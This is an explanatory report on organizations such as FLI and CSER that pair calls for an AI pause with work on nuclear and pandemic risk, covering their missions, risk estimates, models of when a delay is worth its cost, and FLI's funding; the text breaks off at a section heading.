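# Organizations that campaign for an AI pause and also work on nuclear and pandemic risk

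## What these organizations are and what they do

A few organizations work on several threats to human survival, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The two main ones are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns and gives grants, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge that also advises governments. FLI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, while CSER studies the same threats but does not campaign for a halt.

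In the *Physics Today* article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, Feder (2026) counts CSER among "a handful of centers" that take on more than one existential risk, along with the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, which FLI helps to fund. Most groups focus on a single threat, such as climate change or nuclear war. Below, a multi-cause organization is one that works on AI and on nuclear risk, biological risk or both, and a single-issue organization is one that works on only one of the three.

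### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some people use the phrase more narrowly. The University of Cambridge's donor page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* mentions only threats to "the existence of our entire species", which would exclude a permanent collapse of civilization that some people survive.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, uses the term for events that could "significantly harm or even destroy human civilization", according to *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's notice of a talk by GCRI's director. The difference between global catastrophic and existential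 risk matters for funding. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Funders may therefore rank such a war far below AI if they care only about extinction, but may not if they care about the number of deaths.

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes a conditional halt. States would stop dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead without the risk of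 extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse, while people keep the safe applications they have now. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.) A laboratory could resume its work unchanged after a six-month pause, whereas a conditional halt could last for decades.

"AI delay" is a broader term than "AI pause". It covers any long postponement of far more powerful AI, whether through a pause, a ban or a technical stall, so a delay can happen without a successful campaign. An organization can also plan for a delay without taking a view on whether governments should bring it about. For instance, it might study what nuclear dangers would remain through another twenty years without superintelligence.

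Biosecurity covers measures to prevent, detect and withstand harmful biological events, especially engineered pandemics. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, told Feder that such a pandemic is among his worst nightmares because one person alone in a laboratory could make a pathogen, whereas outsiders can detect work on a nuclear weapon. He said he does not know how to remove that danger without intrusive surveillance.

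Nuclear winter is global cooling that occurs when soot from fires after a nuclear war rises into the upper atmosphere. Harvests could fail even in countries that weren't bombed, so nuclear winter is a food supply problem as well as an arms control problem.

### Cambridge in 2012, MIT in 2014

Three people started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012: Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the centre's *About us* page, they wanted to direct "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" to humanity's long-term survival. The first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015. Their work has covered biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and how to manage extreme risks from technology in general.

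The current stated mission of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is to study existential and global catastrophic risks and to "foster a worldwide community dedicated to their mitigation". Since 2023 it has belonged to a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *Our Research* describes two sister centres, both of which work on AI, so CSER is the part of the institute that works across causes. Its teaching is newer. Feder reports that CSER launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. The first class of about 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026, and the centre plans to take its first doctoral students in 2027.

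Tallinn also helped to found FLI. The EA Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute* names four other founders: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The forum is a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. FLI says that it has no affiliation with the movement. FLI launched at MIT on 24 May 2014. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists a panel on synthetic biology, personal genetics, automation, autonomous weapons and long-term AI, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. The launch thus covered both biology and AI, but no listed panelist had nuclear weapons as a subject. According to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*, volunteers ran the institute in its early days, with Krakovna as their coordinator.

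The work of the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk overlapped from early on. In January 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The institute's *Our history* lists the conference as a milestone, and the centre lists it among its achievements and says it helped organize it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives differing accounts of its mission, which vary in how much prominence they give nuclear and biological risk. *Our mission* gives the aim as steering transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". It lists advanced AI, militarized AI, nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms" as the present focus, and puts biological risk in a second group with climate change and biodiversity. *Artificial Intelligence* presents AI, nuclear weapons and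 biotechnology as FLI's three most pressing areas. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the mission as steering technology, "in particular advanced AI", towards "pro-human outcomes", and its account of FLI's policy and educational work covers only AI.

The third version best fits what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. *Our work* lists 33 FLI projects, and only three of the descriptions mention nuclear or biological danger: a policy project on how AI changes nuclear, biological and cyber risk, a film about AI in nuclear command systems, and an open letter on several threats at once. All three also involve AI. The list doesn't show spending, and it omits some of FLI's nuclear work, such as its 2023 video simulation of a war between the United States and Russia. Still, FLI is best thought of as an AI organization that also does some work on nuclear and pandemic risk.

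### What "pairing" means, and who else does it

Organizations that work on AI, nuclear and pandemic risk differ in what they do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) treats the risks as connected. Its *Global systemic risk* argues that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although these can affect one another, a small local shock can cascade, and slow stresses can reduce the world's capacity to absorb a disaster. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, told Feder that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so work on resilience may help against several of them.

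FLI more often pairs these issues through what policy people call convergence work, which is work on how AI changes nuclear, biological or cyber risk. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded XLab, told Feder that worries about AI are generally about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyberattacks. That is true of much convergence work, but it leaves out the danger FLI stresses most, a superintelligence that escapes human control, which could be a threat without a second technology.

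The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) specialized in nuclear and biological security before it added AI to its work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, NTI describes the technology's benefits and risks for nuclear weapons systems and the biological economy, and asks for "new guardrails" against misuse. NTI and the group ReThink Media also commissioned a poll in which nearly 80 percent of registered American voters said that working with China on catastrophic nuclear, AI and bioterrorism threats was in the interest of US national security. The question was about cooperation, so the result is not evidence that voters support a pause.

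The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is a public-information organization and by far the oldest one covered here. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons founded it in 1945. Its *About us* page lists its subjects as nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies", which include AI and biotechnology. The Bulletin covers them together because, according to that page, humans created these dangers and can therefore control them. Its best-known product is the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the danger of man-made catastrophe as minutes or seconds to midnight.

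The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) warns about heavy reliance on opaque AI systems in nuclear command, even when a human makes the final decision, and calls for "appropriate governance" of AI. The Bulletin's main statement for the year, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries. It also urges governments to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, which is made of synthetic organisms whose molecules mirror natural ones and which might escape all natural checks on its spread. The *Bulletin* has not called for governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence.

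Some smaller groups do research or advocacy. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. At the end of 2024 it had its smallest team ever, but it still publishes on the probability of nuclear war, refuges for pandemics and the chance that AI takes over the world. Baum (2026) finds an imminent takeover by language models unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". A group with that view has less reason than FLI to demand an emergency halt. Baum has nonetheless moved towards a different kind of campaigning. He now regrets that he and his colleagues mostly gave neutral advice directly to officials, because this left out ordinary citizens, and he wants experts to help organize them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit, tries to raise public awareness of such risks.

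Other organizations work only on AI. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, and one of its flyers quotes warnings from others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's that on the current approach "we will eventually lose control". ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence and joined FLI's 2024 coalition against deepfakes. Scher and colleagues drafted their proposed treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI-only organizations sometimes compare AI risk with nuclear and pandemic risk. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not commit anyone to work on more than one of these risks, and it does not mention a pause.

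The last column of the table below lists what each organization asks for in its own name, and excludes open letters that staff members signed as individuals. "None stated" means that the organization's descriptions of its mission and work contain no such demand, not that it opposes a pause.

| Organization | Causes covered | Main tools | Own call for a pause or ban on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
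| FLI | AI above all; nuclear weapons; biotechnology | Campaigns, policy advocacy, grants, films, events | Yes: a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years |
| CSER | AI, biological, environmental and nuclear risk, and the links between them | Research, teaching, advice to governments | None stated |
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies | Magazine, website, Doomsday Clock | None stated; asks for talks on military AI |
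| GCRI | AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and others | Research papers, commentary, advice | None stated |
| NTI | Nuclear and biological risk; AI where it affects them | Policy projects, expert meetings, polling | None stated; asks for guardrails |
| MIRI | AI | Research, treaty design | Yes: an international halt until development can proceed without the main risks |
| PauseAI | AI | Public campaigning | Yes: its name is the demand |

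The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls for a moratorium of at least 15 years, to last until developers can offer safety guarantees in proportion to the danger and the public worldwide has deliberated and consented. FLI says its policy team and board decide such positions, and that donors have no say apart from Tallinn, who sits on the board.

FLI is the only one of the five multi-cause organizations in the table with a "yes". Many organizations that work on AI together with nuclear or biological risk have never asked for a pause, so their donors can't assume that the money supports one. FLI itself tends to keep such demands separate from its work on other risks. In 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, in a letter that asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons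 and "ungoverned AI". It called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, in a statement about AI alone.

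## Deciding whether to combine the causes

A group that wants an AI pause can leave nuclear war and pandemics to specialists, as PauseAI does, or work on them itself, as FLI does. The choice depends partly on practical questions, such as whether one staff can know three fields well enough to be useful. It also depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much longer nuclear war and pandemics will remain threats, given that far more powerful AI may arrive soon.

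### What the causes share

Arms races contribute to both nuclear and AI risk. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed both in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk on the risks he had estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Nuclear stockpiles had fallen since 1986, but he now thought they would most likely grow again. In AI, a race between a few laboratories had become one between the largest companies on Earth, and he feared that this would make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought its systems were too dangerous. Weak institutions are another shared cause. Ord had held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control in very high regard before Covid but was disappointed in both. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had withered over decades without a test.

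Some lessons carry over from one field to another. Ord noticed that people united against Covid for only a few months before they split along the usual political lines. A pause campaign that expects to win its case after a frightening AI accident should probably plan for a similarly short period of unity. But a veteran of arms control talks has less to offer on pandemic risk, because one person might make a pathogen, whereas states own nuclear warheads and companies own AI models.

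Researchers can also share methods across causes. University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* cites CSER's skill in structured expert elicitation, a way of questioning experts that controls for their biases when data are too scarce for a forecast. CSER used it for a report on the malicious use of AI, and the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired the centre's management board, used it for a Vatican workshop on the ethics of climate change. CSER has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Its director told Feder that the players were surprisingly easy to persuade to buy more types of weapons, a lesson relevant to both nuclear and autonomous weapons. Breadth also helps with recruitment. Daniel Holz of XLab says his students aren't satisfied when told to pick a single threat.

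These advantages apply mostly to research centres. A campaign needs people who know one bill and one set of legislators well, and a good method for questioning experts such as volcanologists won't help it much.

The argument that combining the causes helps a group form alliances is weaker than it seems, because a single-issue group can invoke the standing of the older causes without working on them. Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, and Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, open an article by quoting the Center for AI Safety's sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The argument is stronger for lasting partnerships. Ord reports that The Elders have built their agenda around existential risks, and a group with some record on nuclear weapons probably has more to offer them than one that works only on AI.

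A funder can combine the causes by supporting separate organizations that specialize in each. *News & research* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists guides for philanthropists on nuclear and biological catastrophe, recommendations on advanced AI, and a report on crisis hotlines. For a donor who wants protection against being wrong about AI, funding several specialists is usually simpler than finding one organization that is good at all the causes.

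### 80,000 Hours and the case for narrowing

80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives career advice, is the clearest recent case of an organization narrowing its focus. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 but had long covered many other global problems too. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It gave three main reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, laws and norms for it were not yet set, and the organization had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well, let alone everything else. It would still cover biosecurity where AI affects it, but would do little or no new research on careers outside AI. It suggested that somebody else start a career advice service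 for nuclear security and biosecurity.

80,000 Hours found that covering several causes took much more away from its AI work in some programs than in others. Listing a non-AI vacancy on its job board barely affected the search for AI vacancies, whereas each article on another subject took the place of one on AI. By the same reasoning, FLI could probably add a nuclear grant with less disruption to its AI work than a nuclear campaign, which would use up its spokespeople's time and its audience's patience.

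In a later review, 80,000 Hours judged that the change had gone well internally. Staff seemed more energetic, the web team had written about AI-enabled power grabs and other neglected AI dangers, and the job board team spent less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours admitted that a longer review would have been less rosy, and it did not estimate what the other causes lost.

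80,000 Hours called narrowing its focus a bet. untanglerfish, a commenter on the EA Forum, wanted it to promise publicly to broaden again if AI investment fell below a set sum or if models missed a set benchmark by 2030. The organization had said only that it planned to identify signs of failure. In early 2026 it changed "AGI by 2030" on its page to "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It kept the same strategy, which is reasonable if AGI arriving at any point within ten years justifies it, but the revision shows why someone might want a written threshold for changing course.

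Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, answered that people and organizations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome in order to do good. This is true, but an organization that stops studying other causes will find it harder to notice if one of them becomes more important than AI.

Individuals have also narrowed their focus. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, explained in an 80,000 Hours interview why he now works only on AGI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a major donor to FLI, has complained that FLI narrowed its focus.

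A pause campaign, unlike a careers service, also risks sending mixed messages. The more its staff stress nuclear war and pandemics, the more they help people who want superintelligence soon in order to remove those dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a world without superintelligence faces a continuing existential risk that looks set to grow, while an aligned superintelligence (one that does what people want) could help to avert wars and counter new bioweapons. The best reply uses Ord's point that language models widen the pool of people who could make a catastrophic pathogen, so a halt to AI progress might hold pandemic risk down for a while. An organization that works on all three dangers needs to have that reply ready, with figures to support it.

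### How much larger is the risk from AI?

In his book, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In 2024 he repeated these figures and said none had changed much relative to his coarse rounding. He thought nuclear risk had risen and the changes in AI and pandemic risk were mixed. His nuclear figure is low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could kill everyone, though a war with much larger arsenals might.

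In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explained that he got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive this century but otherwise agrees with him would therefore use 20%.

The best comparison comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting short-range questions) and 89 experts. Hadshar and the institute compared the results with Ord's estimates. In the table below, extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The pandemic forecasts come from a separate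 survey after the tournament.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |

Like Ord, the superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, but they ranked it below nuclear war as a cause of catastrophe. The AI experts put the risk from AI much higher, at 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert expected a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%.

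Participants stopped updating the AI forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of them doubted that advanced AI would come in time to matter. In a later survey, superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The forecast that assumes AGI is the better one to use now.

The tournament also gives some support to the view that AI should come first. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing yet on such risks, and only in the closing survey. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.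 The relative need for funding may have changed since then. Ord reported in 2024 that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field.

### The hedge in numbers

Even someone who puts AI first may want some protection against being wrong about when it will arrive. Suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive in t years unless something delays it. Let q be the chance of a delay and D its length in years. The expected exposure, that is, the number of years during which a continuing danger such as nuclear war can strike, is then

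t + qD

With t = 3, q = 0.1 and D = 20, the expected exposure is 5 years. The possible delay accounts for two of those years, or 40%, even though it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. The table gives the exposure for other values, with the delay's share in parentheses.

| Chance of a 20-year delay | AI in 3 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 3 years, but older dangers last 10 years more |
|---|---|---|---|
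| 2% | 3.4 years (12%) | 8.4 years (5%) | 13.4 years (3%) |
| 10% | 5 years (40%) | 10 years (20%) | 15 years (13%) |
| 30% | 9 years (67%) | 14 years (43%) | 19 years (32%) |

The 40% figure overstates the strength of the hedge argument. Counting the delay raises the exposure from 3 years to 5, which makes nuclear work about 1.7 times as valuable. That can change the ranking of causes only when they are already close. On Ord's figures, the existential risk over five years is about 0.005% from nuclear war and 0.17% from engineered pandemics. His estimate of AI risk is about 2,000 times the nuclear figure and 60 times the pandemic one.

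The hedge matters much more for slow work. Suppose a treaty or a food reserve takes five years to have any effect. If AI arrives in three years, the project never helps. If a 20-year delay pushes AI's arrival to year 23, the project helps for 18 years. All of its value therefore depends on a delay. 80,000 Hours advises people in every cause to consider work that has an effect sooner. That advice is sound for someone who thinks a delay is very unlikely, but a hedge against delay has to include some projects that would be too slow to help without one.

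Pause campaigners have a special reason to take q seriously, since their campaign aims to raise it. FLI asks for a moratorium of at least 15 years. If its staff give this a 10% chance and otherwise expect transformative AI in three years, the moratorium accounts for about a third of the expected years of exposure to nuclear and pandemic risk. It would be hard to defend a campaign that expected to succeed but had no interest in what would threaten people during the moratorium.

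### Does exposure end when powerful AI arrives?

The formula assumes that nuclear war and pandemics stop mattering once transformative AI exists, either because the AI has taken control or because it has made people safe. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, an EA Forum post, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks. Nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Superintelligence is often seen as a transition risk, which people face only once. The post expresses doubt that successful alignment would make humanity safe, and cites the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung.

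There is good reason to doubt this assumption. Governments would not immediately hand control of their warheads to an AI system, and several rival states might have such systems. The last column of the table allows for this by letting the older dangers continue for ten years after AI arrives. When q is 0.1, total exposure then triples from 5 years to 15, but the delay's share drops to 13%. So anyone who doubts the assumption has more reason to work on nuclear war and pandemics, but hedging against the delay is a smaller part of that reason.

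The formula also assumes that every year is equally dangerous. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between states enough to set off a major war. If the yearly danger doubled at that stage and a pause held the world there, the delay would account for 57% of the danger instead of 40%. A pause that began earlier might avoid this increase.

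The cause of the delay matters too. A treaty between the United States and China would probably come with better relations and a lower risk of war. A war that destroyed the factories that make AI chips would also cause a delay, but a much more dangerous one.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A pause leaves people exposed to the other dangers for longer, so its supporters need to show that it would lower the risk from AI by enough to make up for this. Let r be the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, p₀ the risk from AI without a delay and p₁ the risk from AI after a delay of D years. The delay improves humanity's chances if

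(1 − r)^D × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

The left side is the chance of surviving the delay and then surviving AI, and the right side is the chance of surviving AI now. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 3.4% a century, so r is about 0.035% a year, or 0.7% over 20 years. If p₀ is 10%, a 20-year delay improves the chance of survival if it brings the risk from AI below about 9.4%, so the extra safety work would need to reduce that risk by only about a sixteenth.

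| Assumptions for a 20-year delay | AI risk without delay | AI risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ord's figures, if smarter-than-human AI is certain to come | 20% | 19.4% |
| Ord's other risks, lower AI risk | 2% | 1.3% |
| Ord's figures plus his 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers | 10% | 8.8% |
| Non-AI risk ten times Ord's | 10% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, extinction only, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 0.98% |

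Most of these thresholds are easy to meet if a delay helps safety at all, but they depend on the estimates. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that his AI figure was not so different from 2%, and that the right actions would not be very different either. *Critical Review of The Precipice* objects that the exact probabilities do matter, since Ord's claim that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk rests on them. The objection is fair when applied to delay, because a delay has to remove 6% of the AI risk if that risk is 10%, but a third of it if the risk is 2%. Hadshar's list of other forecasts includes one of 0.0005% for extinction from AI by 2120. Anyone who believes that figure and Ord's others should oppose a long delay, because it would add far more risk from other causes than it could remove from AI.

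*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that a delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. This is a fine rule of thumb, but the outcome depends on how much the delay reduces the risk from AI. If nobody used the extra years to make AI safer, the delay would raise total risk, however dangerous AI was.

The same reasoning can determine how long the delay should be. Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by Binder in which it is best to stop waiting when the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the yearly background risk. For example, if the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, on Ord's figures people should wait about 32 years, until the risk is near 0.3%. This example assumes steady progress for the whole period, which is optimistic.

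All of this again assumes that powerful AI would end the other risks. If it left them unchanged, people would face those risks (r) in the same years with or without a delay. The delay would then add no risk in this calculation, so any reduction in AI risk would justify it.

Bostrom reaches a very different answer because he considers only people now alive, most of whom will die of age or disease within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He assumes an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, and calculates that launching at once would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97%. When he allows for safety progress, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and in many of his scenarios it is a short pause after AGI exists and before its full deployment. The formula above gives a similar result if r is one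 person's chance of dying in a year, about 1 in 40. Only 60% of people would then live through a 20-year delay, and no improvement in safety could justify it unless the initial risk from AI were above 40%. Much of the disagreement over long pauses is therefore about whether future generations count, and better risk estimates would not settle it.

### If catastrophes short of extinction count

Ord's nuclear figure excludes wars from which humanity would recover, so it leaves out nearly everything that most people fear about nuclear war. The superforecasters' figures for catastrophe include the worst of those wars. The superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear war and 1.8% for natural and engineered pandemics together, or about 0.076% a year for nuclear war and pandemics combined.

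On those figures, a 20-year delay brings a 1.5% chance of a nuclear or biological catastrophe. To make up for this, the delay would have to cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2.13% to about 0.6%, a reduction of 70%. If that chance is instead 12%, as the AI experts estimate, a cut to 10.7% would be enough. The calculation counts the death of a tenth of humanity as being as bad as the death of everyone, which few people would accept, so it overstates the harm of delay for anyone who gives extinction extra weight. Even so, people who care mainly about the number of deaths and trust the superforecasters should support a pause only if they expect it to reduce AI risk by a large proportion.

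The same person has the strongest reason to combine the causes, because work on nuclear risk makes a pause safer. If governments could halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe during the pause, the AI risk would have to fall only to about 1.2%, instead of 0.6%. No single organization could halve the nuclear risk. But if a campaigner asks for 20 years without superintelligence, and wants the support of people more worried about nuclear war than about AI, it is fair to ask what would make those 20 years safer.

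## Dividing money, staff and attention

Outsiders can only estimate how much money FLI spends on each of its causes. The audited accounts it publishes sort spending by type of expense, such as payroll or marketing, rather than by AI, nuclear and biological risk. The available substitutes are lists of grants, projects and articles, and each can be badly misleading.

### What FLI's accounts show

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 put total spending at $46.2 million.

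| Spending in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | $26.7 million | 58% |
| Marketing and communications | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Payroll | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Legal and professional fees | $4.4 million | 9% |
| Contracts and awards | $2.0 million | 4% |
| Travel and events | $1.7 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $0.6 million | 1% |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to its tax filings on ProPublica. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page listed 49% of that year's spending as grants and 11% as media and outreach. Spending on each therefore roughly tripled the following year, although the share for media and outreach barely changed.

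In the notes to its 2025 accounts, FLI says only that the grants support "a global research program aimed at keeping artificial intelligence beneficial to humanity". That wording may well date from its first grant program in 2015. It doesn't rule out grants on other subjects, but it gives no reason to expect many.

Staff titles don't show how FLI divides its work among causes either. Besides the executive director, its 2024 tax filing lists five senior employees, who run the futures program, operations, communications, US policy and policy in general. None of their titles mentions a cause. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff, and someone who works on US policy may spend a week on biological risk and the next month on AI bills. Only time records would show the balance, and an organization could collect them by asking staff to log their hours by cause for a few sample weeks each year.

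### FLI's one donor

A single donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025. That donor is a sister organization that spends money FLI once gave it, which makes FLI's situation unusual. Most charities that relied this heavily on one donor would have to follow its wishes or risk collapse.

The accounts do not name the donor, but they record $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization, out of total revenue of $45.4 million. Lightcone began in 2022, and its tax filing for that year is on Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofits' filings. Its four directors were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom also sat on FLI's five-member board. Lightcone received $162.6 million, nearly all of its income, from related organizations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a search site for fundraisers, lists an FLI grant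 of exactly that amount "to establish the Lightcone Foundation".

Most of this money must have come from Vitalik Buterin, whom FLI calls its largest donor by far. FLI spent less than $500,000 in 2020. In 2021 it received contributions worth $670.5 million, mainly Buterin's gift of the meme cryptocurrency SHIB.

FLI also relied on Lightcone before 2025. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. The site's dates are unreliable, but the amounts fit FLI's total contributions of $4.9 million in 2023 and $21.1 million in 2024. Subtracting the larger grant from the 2024 total leaves about $87,000, close to the $85,000 that FLI reported from individual and new donors.

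The arrangement gives FLI stability for a while. Lightcone's listed assets of $174.4 million would pay for grants to FLI at the 2025 rate for a little under four years, ignoring investment returns and Lightcone's other grants. FLI can keep up its 2025 spending for only a few years unless its investments do very well or it finds new donors, which matters to groups seeking long-term support from it.

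The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses donations from Big Tech, from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and from governments, according to its current *Finances* page. The page lists Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies FLI would refuse, though Musk paid for FLI's first grant program. Buterin has no formal or informal role in FLI's decisions. Tallinn, a past donor, votes as one of five directors under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

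These rules protect FLI from outside pressure, which matters because it wants to halt the work of some very rich companies. They also give outsiders little say over which causes it chooses. Contributions from everyone except Lightcone came to about $37,000 in 2025, so FLI would lose little if a donor who wanted more nuclear work withheld a gift. That leaves the boards to check each other, and in 2022 Lightcone counted only one of its four voting directors as independent.

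### The $373 million of 2022

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show grants of $372.7 million in 2022 and $9.9 million in 2023. Treating the 2022 figure as ordinary charitable spending would make every real program look tiny as a share of the institute's spending.

About half of the sum is traceable. Lightcone received $162.6 million and the Future of Life Foundation, another sister body, received $25.0 million, for a total of $187.6 million. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, drawn from that foundation's own tax filing, confirms the amount and year of the second grant. The remaining $185.1 million is unexplained, and no other grant in Kindora's list is larger than $10 million.

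Kindora's list needs to be read with care. It dates the grant that set up Lightcone to 2025, when FLI's grants totaled $26.7 million. The site also puts FLI's annual giving at $207.1 million, more than four times FLI's total spending in 2025.

The traced grants should not count as spending on any cause, because the money had only moved between related organizations. Counting them would also count some dollars twice. Lightcone had returned about $70.5 million to FLI by the end of 2025, and that money appears in the accounts again when FLI spends it.

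FLI's biggest known commitment to nuclear work is a set of ten research grants from 2023, reportedly worth about $4.06 million. The table compares these grants with FLI's spending over five years.

| What counts as spending, 2021–2025 | Total | Nuclear research grants |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the accounts | $475.0 million | 0.9% |
| Without the 2022 grants to the two sister bodies | $287.4 million | 1.4% |
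| Without any 2022 grants | $102.3 million | 4.0% |

The last row is probably the most useful, although it leaves out some real grants from 2022, such as one to CSER. If the missing $185.1 million included large nuclear or biological grants, all three rows would be too low. FLI could settle this by publishing the 2022 recipients and amounts.

Some of the money may be hard to trace. In 2022 Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends later grants, and the charity's tax filing doesn't show which account funded which grant.

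### Counting grants, projects and articles

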